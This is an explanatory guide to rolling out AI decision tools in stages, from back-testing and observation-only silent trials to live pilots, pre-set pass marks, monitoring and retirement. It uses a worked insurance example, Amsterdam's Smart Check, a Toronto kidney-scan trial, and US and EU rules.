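# Staged rollout of AI decision tools, from observation-only running to live pilots, release and retirement

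## What a staged rollout is and why organisations use one

A staged rollout brings an AI decision tool into use by giving it authority in steps. A decision tool is software that scores, recommends or takes decisions about cases. It may be a predictive model, a language model or an agent. Its authority is what its output is allowed to do. The output may have no effect, advise a person, take effect after a person approves it, or take effect alone within limits. A tool's authority is separate from its ability. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) describes a design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting in which the model computes forecasts but cannot publish them, and publication waits for a planner's review.

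The full sequence starts with a test on past cases. The tool then runs in observation-only mode on real incoming cases, where its output is hidden from decision-makers and does not affect decisions. In the live pilot that follows, the tool influences a limited number of real decisions under conditions fixed in advance. The organisation then expands the tool's use, monitors it and eventually retires it. Between stages, the tool must pass a gate, a decision point where it has to meet written evidence requirements before it gains authority or handles more cases.

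The order follows the principle that oversight should match how close a tool is to affecting people, which Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) set out in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*. They wrote for institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, and began from guidance on medical devices. They argue that the principle also holds outside medicine, since a student who gets biased course recommendations is in much the same position as a patient who gets a biased diagnosis.

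### An insurer tests its tool on past claims

A hypothetical insurer screens 1,000 claims a week. Seventy need a manual check, for example because an invoice is missing or the dates do not match. The other 930 could go straight to payment. Claims handlers currently find the doubtful claims by reading. The insurer acquires a tool that scores each claim and flags those above a threshold.

At the first stage the tool has no authority. It scores claims that the insurer closed long ago, and analysts compare its flags with what is now known about them. For one past week they might count:

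| | Needed a check | Needed no check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56 | 93 | 149 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 837 | 851 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The tool flags 56 of the 70 claims that need a check, so its sensitivity is 80%. It leaves alone 837 of the 930 sound claims, so its specificity is 90%. The other 93 sound claims, which it flags by mistake, are false positives. They outnumber the correct flags even at 90% specificity because there are 13 sound claims for every claim that needs a check. About three in eight flagged claims have a real problem.

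Lowering the threshold catches more of the 70 claims that need a check, but also flags more of the 930 sound ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises how well the tool ranks claims across every possible threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold falls, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen claim needing a check scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. The week's claims form 70 × 930 = 65,100 such pairs. If the tool ranks the right claim higher in 57,288 of them, its AUROC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A tool with a high AUROC can still have a badly placed threshold or poor calibration, where the share of claims scored 20% that need a check is not close to 20%.

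Seventy claims is also a small sample. If the week's claims had been slightly different, the tool might have caught 52 or 60 of them instead of 56. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For 56 of 70, the interval runs from about 69% to 88%. Ten weeks with the same hit rate, 560 of 700, would narrow it to between 77% and 83%.

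### Why a good score on past cases does not settle the matter

More past weeks would narrow the confidence interval further, but the insurer would still be unsure how the tool will do next month. The interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample. It applies to future claims only if they come from the same source as past ones and reach the tool in the same form. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) list things that can change once a medical tool leaves development, each of which has an equivalent at the insurer: the mix of patients, the way staff record data, local information systems, the workflow and the behaviour of clinicians.

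The first difference is in the data. A closed claim has a complete file, including the repair invoice and the assessor's note, but neither may exist on the morning a new claim arrives. A tool that relied on those fields in testing will then have to work without them. In medicine, *The silent trial* reports that an AI model for infant kidney scans fell from an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.50, no better than guessing, when it was first run on new patients.

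Live cases can also differ from past ones, because a hailstorm or a new type of policy changes which claims come in. The past files also reflect what handlers chose to check. An insurer knows for certain that a claim was bad only if somebody checked it, so the claims recorded as bad are the ones handlers already knew how to spot. A tool that learns from these records may miss the same kinds of bad claims that handlers missed, and a test on the same files would count those misses as correct.

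People's behaviour is the hardest of the three to predict from old records, because nobody had the tool at the time. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) shows how much it can matter. The researchers gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or to a control group. Tested alone, the models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now, so the trial is a poor guide to what a current model knows, but it is still good evidence that a tool's score alone doesn't show how well people will do with it. At the insurer, handlers who come to trust the tool might stop reading unflagged claims and let all 14 of its misses through, including some that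 they would once have caught. Or, after a few weeks with 93 false alarms a week, they might start dismissing the flags without checking them.

An organisation also can't assume that someone else has settled these points. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports an analysis of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025. Only 2.5% had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated just three for clinical effectiveness. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases for empirical work on medical AI after development and ended up with 18 studies and reports.

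### What the later stages add

In observation-only mode, the insurer's tool scores each week's claims as they arrive, but no handler sees the results. This shows whether the tool copes with live data and the current mix of cases. Longo, Merone and colleagues (2026), in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, value the stage because its data reflect the real case mix and workflow, which retrospective data may not. The insurer can also use the results to adjust the tool before anyone depends on it. A British hospital project, described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, hid its tool's output from radiologists and clinicians at first, then used the findings to choose settings and prepare the safety case. Observation-only running cannot show how handlers will respond to a flag, since they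 have not seen one. *AI as an intervention* makes the same distinction between silent trials, which test how the model behaves under live conditions, and prospective trials, preferably randomised, which test its effect on patients.

The live pilot is the first stage at which the tool can help or harm a claimant. Handlers see its flags on a limited number of claims, and named people hold stop authority, the power to halt the tool without further approval. The insurer can now test whether handlers with the tool do better than the baseline, the measured performance of the existing process. A randomised comparison is the cleanest test. The insurer randomly assigns 500 of the week's 1,000 claims to handlers who see the flags and 500 to handlers who do not, so any difference between the groups is due to the tool or chance. Each group has about 35 claims that need a check. Suppose a later audit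 of all 1,000 claims shows that handlers with the tool caught 30 of their 35, and handlers without it caught 25. The gap is 14 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +33, so the insurer cannot rule out from one week's data that the tool made no difference or did slight harm. A pilot of ordinary length is also too short to detect rare errors or habits that take a year to form.

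In an expansion, the insurer gives the tool more claims, more authority or both. Giving it more claims shows the insurer whether the pilot's result holds in other branches and among handlers who did not volunteer. If the insurer also lets the tool send low-scoring claims straight to payment, it removes the handler who caught some of the tool's misses during the pilot, so the pilot's figures no longer apply.

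During monitoring, the tool keeps its approved authority and the insurer keeps measuring whether it still works. A successful rollout makes this harder, because once handlers check only the claims the tool flags, the records no longer show the 14 it misses each week. Sensitivity will then look perfect unless somebody checks a random sample of the unflagged claims.

Retirement is the planned, recorded withdrawal of the tool, after which it again has no authority over decisions. By then the insurer needs to know whether its staff can still do the work without it, and which past decisions need correcting. Longo and colleagues say the criteria for suspending a medical tool should be written down before it goes live. Their criteria are performance below a set threshold, a confirmed adverse event or a request from the review board. They also warn that project teams may dissolve when a study ends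 and leave the model without an owner, so that in practice nobody is responsible for switching it off.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department went through much of this sequence with Smart Check, a tool that scored benefit applications to decide which ones deserved investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project using the city's own models and data. The developers trained the tool on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics that excluded gender, nationality and age. The first version, in May 2022, was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants of non-Western nationality as those of Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The team reweighted the training data until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. Internal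 tests then showed a 20% gain in accuracy over caseworkers. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the tool judged applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

In the 2023 pilot, Smart Check assessed nearly 1,600 real applications, and a human also reviewed each one. The city had built the tool to flag fewer applicants than the existing process, but it flagged more, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that warranted scrutiny. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the tool now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The responsible city official stopped the pilot that November, although project staff wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing.

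This evidence is unusually well documented, because outsiders checked part of it. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The case supports running a pilot before relying on a tool, but it also suggests that the city could have learned some of the pilot's lessons more easily. The published accounts describe no observation-only period between the tests on past cases and the pilot. The city could have counted flags without letting the tool influence decisions, and a few weeks of running it with its output hidden would probably have shown that it was flagging too many people. Stopping also had a drawback, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women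 and Dutch nationals.

### Where the practice comes from

Organisations ran new systems beside old ones long before machine learning. In the Society of Actuaries' *Electronic Data Processing* (1962), a staff member of the insurer Crown Life describes an early example. The company moved all its ordinary policy work to a new computer system on 1 January 1962, after three years of preparation and six months of running a 10% sample in parallel. Service was still disrupted for about six weeks. The system processed surrenders faster than it recorded premiums, so at least one customer received a payout before the last premium was credited. It also set off automatic loans and surrenders on policies whose payments had not yet been entered. Such faults come from the timing between processes at full load, so a 10% sample was perhaps unlikely to expose them.

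Gleason (1968), in *The Role of the Period of Transition*, compared parallel running with other changeover methods for the US Army and preferred direct conversion, in which the old system stops and the new one takes over at once. Gleason granted that parallel running lets an organisation find faults while it can still rely on the old system, but objected that it doubles the work and that busy staff neglect whichever system does not count yet. Gleason also cited a suspicion that analysts grow careless when they know a parallel run will catch their mistakes. Both concerns also apply to observation-only mode.

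Mismatches are harder to interpret when an AI tool is involved. If two payroll systems produce different figures, something is broken. But when the insurer's tool and a handler disagree about a claim, either may be right, and somebody has to look again. IBM's manual for its 1130 computer already warned of the time spent deciding which system, "if either, was right".

Software companies developed a live variant called the canary release, named after the birds miners used to detect gas. Engineers move a small share of users to the new version, keep the rest on the old one, and increase the share if nothing breaks. Medicine uses an observation-only variant called the silent trial, in which the tool's output is kept out of patient care.

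### Names that match and names that mislead

*Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) treats "silent trial", "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as synonyms. All four, like "shadow mode", mean observation-only running.

A/B testing is live because some users get version A, others get version B, and both groups experience the consequences. A canary release is live too, and Google's *Canarying Releases* calls it "effectively an A/B testing process" because the users left on the old version serve as a control group. *Canary Release* distinguishes the two by purpose. A canary should reveal a fault within minutes or hours, while an A/B test may need days to measure which version does better. A claims tool pilot that passes a quick check for faults has therefore not yet shown any benefit. Phased rollout and incremental rollout are other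 names for the canary method. Blue-green deployment differs because it switches all traffic at once, as arc42's *Canary deployment* points out.

"Pilot" varies in meaning more than any other rollout term. Gleason used it for running data from an earlier period through the new system, which today would count as a test on past cases. In the IBM manual, it meant running the old and new systems side by side in one or a few departments. A supplier who reports a successful pilot may mean either of these or a live pilot, and a buyer can find out by asking whether anyone acted on the output.

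## Setting the scope, the baseline and the pass marks

An organisation should write the rollout plan before the tool scores its first live case, because once results are in, everyone involved can see which comparison and pass mark would favour the tool. The plan states what use the organisation is testing, how well the existing process already does the job, and what results would justify the next step.

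### A use at a stated scope

Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, argues that approval decisions should apply to a use at a stated scope, rather than to a tool or an idea. Scope covers the tool's authority, how closely people review its output, limits on each transaction, case volume, the setting and the people affected. The paper's running example, which uses invented figures, is a tool for customer refunds. As a recommender, it suggests a refund and a person decides. As an approval-gated executor, it issues each refund once a person has approved it. As an autonomous executor, it issues refunds alone up to a cap. The three versions serve the same business purpose but need different evidence, because a person can ignore a bad recommendation, whereas the autonomous version pays a wrong refund before anyone has checked it.

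Under Srivastava's rules for reusing evidence, results gathered at a lower level of authority or under closer human review never count towards a higher level or looser review. Results from a smaller volume can count at up to six times that volume, with a written justification and a discount on the measured benefit. In one example, doubling a recommender's $500 refund limit sends it back for a longer pilot, and reviewing only a sample of cases instead of every one sends it back for redesign. The sixfold cap is Srivastava's own choice, and nobody has tested it in a real organisation.

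The insurer could test a scope such as "advise handlers on household claims, with a handler reading every claim", whereas "use AI to screen claims" is too vague to approve. If the insurer later wants to pay low-scoring claims without a handler, that is a new use and needs its own plan.

### Measuring the existing process

A tool that catches 80% of the claims needing a check is better than handlers who catch 70%, but worse than handlers who catch 90%. The insurer does not yet know its handlers' catch rate, because it has counted only the bad claims they found.

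An audit can estimate how many claims handlers miss. Suppose that over four weeks handlers pull 320 of 4,000 claims for a manual check, and 200 of those turn out to need it. Auditors then draw 600 claims at random from the 3,680 that handlers passed, and find 13 that needed a check, or 2.2%. At that rate handlers missed about 80 claims, so they caught 200 of about 280, or 71%. Because the estimate depends on only 13 missed claims, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 60% to 81%.

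The tool's 80% looks better than that, but the baseline also shows that the tool flags more sound claims by mistake. Handlers wrongly pulled 120 of about 3,720 sound claims, or 3%, while the tool flagged 10%. In an average week, the tool would find 6 more claims that need a check and flag 63 more sound ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a missed claim costs and how long an honest customer waits. The two catch rates are comparable only if the insurer measures both on the same audited claims, not on its old records.

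The insurer should also break down the baseline by group. Say a fifth of the sound claims come from new customers, and handlers wrongly pull 6% of those, against 2.5% of everyone else's. If a pilot later shows the same 3.5-point gap, the insurer will know that the gap existed before the tool. Amsterdam had analysed its caseworkers' decisions as well as Smart Check's. Without that analysis, it would not have known that stopping Smart Check meant going back to biased decisions.

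The other measures depend on how the tool is meant to help. Srivastava requires every claim of value to name a mechanism (better decisions, speed, cost, quality or capacity), a baseline and an observable outcome. The approval-gated refund tool does not change which refunds people approve, so a count of changed decisions would show no benefit. Its value would be the handling time it saves, minus the time approvers spend. In another invented case, a knowledge assistant performs well and staff adopt it, but it loses about $162,000 a year compared with the process it replaced.

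### Whether a pilot is worth its cost

A pilot pays for itself only if its result might change what the organisation does. Decision theory has two measures of what that information is worth. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is how much better off the organisation would be, on average, if it could learn the truth before deciding. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the average gain from running a particular experiment, whose results may be inaccurate. EVSI can never exceed EVPI, so a pilot that costs more than the EVPI is not worth running for its information.

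Suppose the insurer thinks the tool has a 60% chance of being useful and bringing in $400,000 over three years, and a 40% chance of losing $300,000. Adopting it straight away is worth 0.6 × $400,000 − 0.4 × $300,000 = $120,000 on average. With perfect information, the insurer would adopt the tool only if it were useful, which is worth 0.6 × $400,000 = $240,000 on average. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference, $120,000.

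Now suppose a pilot gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the tool is useful or not.

| Pilot result | Chance of this result | Chance the tool is useful, given the result | Average value of adopting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 56% | 86% | $300,000 | Adopt |
| Unfavourable | 44% | 27% | −$109,000 | Do not adopt |

With the pilot, the insurer can expect 0.56 × $300,000 = $168,000. That is $48,000 more than adopting at once, so the EVSI is $48,000. The pilot is therefore worth running at $40,000 but not at $60,000, even though both prices are below the EVPI.

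A pilot that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing to the insurer. Adopting the tool would still have a positive average value ($50,000) after an unfavourable result, so the insurer would adopt it whatever the pilot showed. The pilot's value also depends on the starting probabilities. A project sponsor who is 90% sure that the tool is useful will calculate an EVPI of only $30,000 and conclude that no pilot is worth $40,000. Somebody other than the sponsor should therefore set the probabilities, and it is worth repeating the calculation with more pessimistic ones.

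Srivastava applies the same reasoning to the refund tool, with a range of possible values in place of two outcomes:

| Version of the refund tool | Cost of live pilot | EVPI | EVSI | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | $80,000 | $157,000 | $151,000 | Fund the pilot |
| Approval-gated executor | $140,000 | $342,000 | $335,000 | Redesign the scope first |
| Autonomous executor | $200,000 | $89,000 | $86,000 | Observation-only run |

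The approval-gated executor will not be piloted, although it has the highest expected value of sample information (EVSI), at $335,000. At the proposed volume and refund limit, its risk rating would be too high even if every safeguard worked, so no pilot result could lead to approval. The EVSI figure assumes that the organisation could approve the executor after a good pilot, which its rules forbid.

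These EVSI figures are all within 4% of the EVPI, so the model treats the pilots as almost perfectly informative. The only pilot error it includes is chance variation between cases. Real pilots have other sources of error, such as staff trying harder because they know someone is watching, so a real EVSI would probably be lower. The calculation also counts only the organisation's financial gains and losses, so harm to customers needs separate limits. Srivastava likewise does not let projected value make up for a failed risk check, including a further check on expected losses.

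### What an observation-only run is worth

Srivastava recommends a $15,000 observation-only run for the autonomous refund tool and gives it an EVSI of zero on the value side. The run produces an error rate but no savings to measure. A low enough error rate could support a later live pilot in which a person approves every refund. The run therefore informs a decision about risk, but Srivastava does not estimate the dollar value of that information.

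The figure is zero because it counts only realised benefit, but a hidden run can still provide evidence of the tool's value. If the insurer's run showed that the tool caught 50% of bad claims instead of 80%, its managers would expect smaller savings and might drop the project before paying for a pilot. A broader calculation would count the value of that information, although the insurer can't book any savings until handlers have used the flags.

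### A gate document for the insurer

The insurer uses the document below at the end of the live pilot to decide whether handlers should see the tool's flags on all claims instead of half. The insurer signs it before any live data arrive.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use and scope | Version 1 advises handlers on household claims. A handler reads every claim and makes every decision. |
| Permission sought | The same use on 1,000 claims a week instead of 500 |
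| Comparison | Random assignment each week: 500 claims to handlers who see flags, 500 to handlers who do not |
| Primary measure | Share of claims needing a check that handlers catch. Auditors re-check every claim without knowing its group. |
| Pass mark | The 95% confidence interval for the difference lies wholly above zero, and the tool stays within every harm limit |
| Harm limits | Handlers who see flags wrongly pull at most 6% of sound claims. No sound claim waits more than ten working days because of a flag. |
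| Groups checked | New customers, customers over 70, people who claim on paper. For each, the rate of wrongly pulled claims is at most 5 points above that of other customers. |
| Minimum cases | 400 claims needing a check on each side of the comparison |
| Dates | 1 March to 28 May 2027 |
| Decision-maker | The chief risk officer, who does not manage the project |
| If the tool fails | No improvement, or a harm limit exceeded: the insurer switches the flags off |
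| If results are unclear | Any other result, or too few cases: one extension of 13 weeks at the same volume. The combined results must then pass with a 99% interval, or the flags go off. |

The minimum number of cases depends on the baseline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 71% to 80%, the insurer needs each side of the pilot to include about 390 claims that require a check. Each side receives about 35 of these a week, so 13 weeks should bring in 455 per side and leave room for quiet weeks. The insurer should know before the pilot starts that the result will most likely be inconclusive if the true improvement is only 3 points.

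The group limit is set at 5 percentage points to allow for chance. Handlers already wrongly pull new customers' claims 3.5 points more often than other people's. With the number of claims in this pilot, a true gap of 3.5 points could easily be measured as 4 or 4.5, so a limit of exactly 3.5 would, about half the time, fail a tool that did no worse than the handlers. The 5-point limit avoids most of those false alarms but would also let a small real increase through.

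The last entry probably matters most in practice, because without it an unclear result leaves the tool running simply because nobody has decided to turn it off. The interval is a stricter 99% because a second attempt gives a useless tool another chance to pass by luck. The document covers only the decision at the end of the pilot, and separate stopping rules let named people halt the pilot earlier.

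### Why pass marks chosen afterwards are weak evidence

A pass mark tests a tool only if the tool could have failed it. If handlers using the tool catch 76% of bad claims and the insurer sets the pass mark at 75% after seeing that result, the tool could not have failed.

In the refund example, Srivastava's cautious estimate of the recommender's annual value is $164,750. With a required minimum of $150,000, the tool passes and expands, but with a minimum of $200,000, it goes back for a longer pilot. Both minimums sound reasonable, so a manager who has already seen the estimate can choose the one that gives the decision they want.

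Choosing the measure afterwards causes the same trouble. Suppose the tool makes no difference, and the insurer looks at ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the report presents only a measure that improved, the tool will appear to work.

If the pilot reveals an unforeseen harm, the insurer should act on it even though the document set no limit for it, because wrongly pausing a tool usually does less harm than wrongly expanding it. An unexpected benefit is a reason to write a new document and test for that benefit on new cases.

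### US federal agencies

US federal agencies must do some of this planning under Memorandum M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which sets minimum practices for high-impact AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety, or access to housing, credit or insurance. It still counts as high-impact if a person reviews the decision.

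Before such a use begins, the agency must test the tool in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If it can't see the supplier's code or data, it must find another way, such as querying the service and observing the outputs. It must also complete an impact assessment that covers:

- the purpose and expected benefit, compared with existing agency processes
- the quality of the data and its fitness for the purpose
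- effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- costs and expected savings
- a schedule for reassessment
- comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the tool
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk

The first item requires a baseline, but the memorandum sets no pass marks. Agencies must also monitor the tool, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, collect feedback, and offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and must recertify each waiver every year.

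Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they meet four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The chief AI officer must certify it, and the agency must track the certification centrally. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in or out where possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

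The exemption makes small trials easier, but it also relaxes the duty to test just when a tool first affects real people. It sets no number for "limited", so a cautious agency would write a maximum number of cases and an end date into the certification.

The rule on discontinuing a tool is firmer. If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Agencies must have a plan for suspending a poorly performing tool until they have fixed it, and must end its use altogether if they cannot properly mitigate the risk.

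### Testing in real-world conditions under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets further conditions on the pilot itself. *Article 60* covers real-world tests of high-risk systems before they go on the market or into service, outside the supervised test environments that the Act calls regulatory sandboxes. The provider, usually the developer, must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority. The plan describes the test's objectives, methods, monitoring, duration, location and population, and these items overlap heavily with Srivastava's idea of scope. The authority must approve the plan, but where national law allows tacit approval, the plan is approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days.

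A test may last six months, and the provider can extend it by up to six more after notifying the authority and explaining why. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests are exempt from consent where asking for it would make the test impossible, but they must not have any negative effect on participants. Qualified staff must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's outputs. Article 61, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the consent information to explain how participants can request this. The provider must report any serious incident and either fix the problem immediately or suspend or end the test.

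The Act's definition of real-world testing does not depend on whether anyone acts on the output, so the rules may apply to some observation-only runs as well as to live pilots. Calling the work research does not avoid the rules, because Article 2(8), in the copy held by the legal database ETO Agora, exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not real-world testing.

These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, changed the scope of the testing rules and the related timetable. Article 60 originally covered only the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, but it now also covers AI in many regulated products. A new Article 60a lets member states set up similar schemes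 for further product types, including machinery. Each country must have a regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027.

The main duties for high-risk systems start later, on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The testing rules therefore began to apply 16 months before the first duties that a test is meant to check. The postponed part of the Act includes Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, so it is unclear how authorities will treat borderline systems in the meantime. A provider planning a pilot in 2027 would be wise to ask the authority first.

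## Running the tool in observation-only mode

Once the insurer has written its plan, it can connect the tool to live claims and later compare the tool's scores with the handlers' decisions. The comparison is useful only if the tool stays the same throughout and handlers never see its output.

### Setting up the run

The insurer first fixes the version, meaning one exact combination of model, prompt, threshold, data sources, interface and permissions. If analysts lower the threshold in the third week, the results from the first two weeks describe a different version. Language models are harder to keep fixed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that providers release new models, organisations adjust their prompts, and the documents a model draws on change. An insurer using a language model should pin the provider's model version if the contract allows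 it, and keep dated copies of the prompt and documents.

If the run exposes a fault in the tool, the team can fix it but should then restart the observation period. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an automatic checker for the output of a system of language-model agents. On its first hidden run, the checker raised a false alarm about a star-rating field that some ten content sources repeat for good reason. In live use, the alarm would have come back every day. The developers fixed the rule that same day, before the planned 26-day window opened, and the checker raised no alarms during the window. This is only limited evidence that false alarms are rare, because a checker that raised one on one day in nine would still get through 26 days without any about 5% of the time. With no alarms to examine, the developers also could not tell whether the checker would catch a real fault in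 live use.

The next job is to find new cases and pass each one to the tool once. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this for pathology laboratories. Three institutions have used it to test a model that predicts a gene mutation from images of tissue slides. The software searches the laboratory's records on a schedule, looking back over a set period each time. Because those periods overlap, it gives every combination of slide and model version a unique key and skips any it has already submitted. A failed run gets its own record, and staff can retry it under a separate key.

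Results go into a store that handlers and their managers cannot open. Longo and colleagues' *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* likewise recommends keeping the output of a hidden run out of the medical record. It also recommends stress-testing the tool at this stage with difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants. The insurer could try blurred photographs and empty documents.

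The log for one claim might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1, threshold 0.30 |
| Claim received | Tuesday, 09:14 |
| Inputs | Copy of every field and document the tool read; repair invoice missing |
| Tool scored the claim | Tuesday, 09:16 |
| Score and flag | 0.34, flagged |
| Errors and retries | None |
| Handler's decision | Paid, Tuesday, 11:40 |
| Audit result, added three weeks later | Needed a check: the invoice never arrived |

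The team has to save the score when the tool produces it. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to giving automated workflows more freedom step by step, warns against reconstructing predictions from logs later. By then a missing invoice may have arrived, and the tool would be scoring a fuller file than the handler saw.

Auditors determine the outcomes without seeing the scores, and analysts later join the two sets of records. GitHub also advises recording which person or program made each later correction, because not every change to a file is reliable evidence. For example, if a rule automatically closes claims after 60 days, the closure of a claim does not prove that the claim was sound.

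The log also shows how often the tool produced nothing useful. Suppose that in one week the tool fails to score 6 of the 70 claims that need a check before a handler decides them. It flags 52 of the other 64, or 81%, but that is only 74% of all 70. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* therefore includes missing data, delays and patients outside the model's range among the things a silent phase should measure, along with accuracy and calibration. A live run can also show that the earlier test used the wrong past cases. *DEPLOYR* gives the example of test sets that leave out patients for reasons nobody could have known when the model made its prediction. The insurer would make that mistake if it tested only on claims that customers did not later withdraw.

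### Choosing how long to run it

The run has to last long enough to include enough claims that need a check to measure the tool's sensitivity. If sensitivity is about 80%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points requires 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05², or about 246 such claims. At 70 a week, that takes just under four weeks. Measuring it to within 2.5 points would take 14 weeks. If new customers make a fifth of these claims, the insurer sees only 14 a week from them and needs about 18 weeks to measure sensitivity for that group to within 5 points.

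Four weeks of claims may not be typical, though. The insurer can learn little about burst pipes in January from a run in June, so it might add a shorter run in winter. It also has to wait for outcomes, so if an audit takes three weeks, the results of a four-week run won't be complete until week seven.

Some outcomes take much longer to observe. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports an observation-only run of a model that predicts homelessness. Using data up to 1 September 2022, the researchers listed 100 people at risk of becoming homeless within 12 months, and they could not check the predictions until August 2023. By then 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services, close to the one in five they expected. Twelve people on the list had received rental assistance through the existing process, which may have kept some of them housed. A few of the apparent errors may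 therefore have been correct predictions.

*AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the one of interest. The insurer could use the auditor's verdict instead of waiting for disputed claims to settle. How reliable this is depends on how closely the verdicts match the settlements, which the insurer can check on old claims that have both.

### How hidden output leaks

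Output can reach handlers without anyone opening the results store. A developer might add the score to the claim screen for debugging and forget to remove it, or the work queue might sort claims by a field that the tool fills in. An analyst who notices an obviously bad claim may mention it to a colleague.

A leak can make a good tool look worse than the process it was meant to improve. Suppose handlers working alone catch 50 of the 70 claims that need a check (71%), and the tool flags 56 of the 70 (80%), including 14 of the 20 that handlers miss. If the flags leak and handlers act on them, the records will show handlers catching 64 claims (91%), apparently without help. The tool's 80% will then be compared with 91% instead of 71%.

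A leak can also make a bad tool look good. If the insurer counts a claim as bad whenever a handler pulls it, a leaked flag that persuades a handler to pull the claim is counted as correct, whether or not the claim was bad. Similarly, a surgeon who operates because of a high score makes a prediction of surgery come true. But if staff act on a leaked warning and prevent the problem, a correct prediction looks like a false alarm. El Arab and colleagues describe the same effect in tools already in use, where one study found that successful models seemed to get worse because staff had acted on their warnings.

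The obvious protections are restricting access to the results and logging who opens them. Analysts can also check for a leak by scoring claims from the month before the run and calculating what share of the claims the tool flags were pulled by handlers. If handlers pulled 35% of those claims before the run and pull 45% of flagged claims during it, while their rate on other claims stays the same, somebody has probably seen the flags.

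### The Toronto kidney scans

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues ran an early and well-documented silent trial at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children in 2020, and reported it two years later in *The silent trial*. Their model used ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine, to predict which kidneys would need surgery. Some recover without treatment, and the researchers hoped to spare those infants invasive tests.

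The team had trained the model on 1,643 kidney observations from 294 patients, and it scored an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of them. From August to December, clinicians treated new patients as usual while a separate research team ran the model on their scans and recorded its predictions. On 523 new kidney observations from 150 patients, the model flagged every kidney and its AUROC was 0.50.

The researchers suspected three causes of the model's poor performance. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and adjustment. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51, and experiments that blanked out one or the other reached at most 0.57.

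The cause was a difference in file format, as the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Putting the new images through the same preparation steps did not help, but the AUROC rose to 0.85 when the team also saved them as JPEGs and reloaded them. Unlike PNG compression, JPEG compression discards some detail, so the model had probably come to rely on traces of compression that have no medical meaning.

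| Scans | Change to model or data | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past scans | None | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | None | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Age and side added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Age and side added, file format matched | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial | As above, and retrained with scans from the first trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

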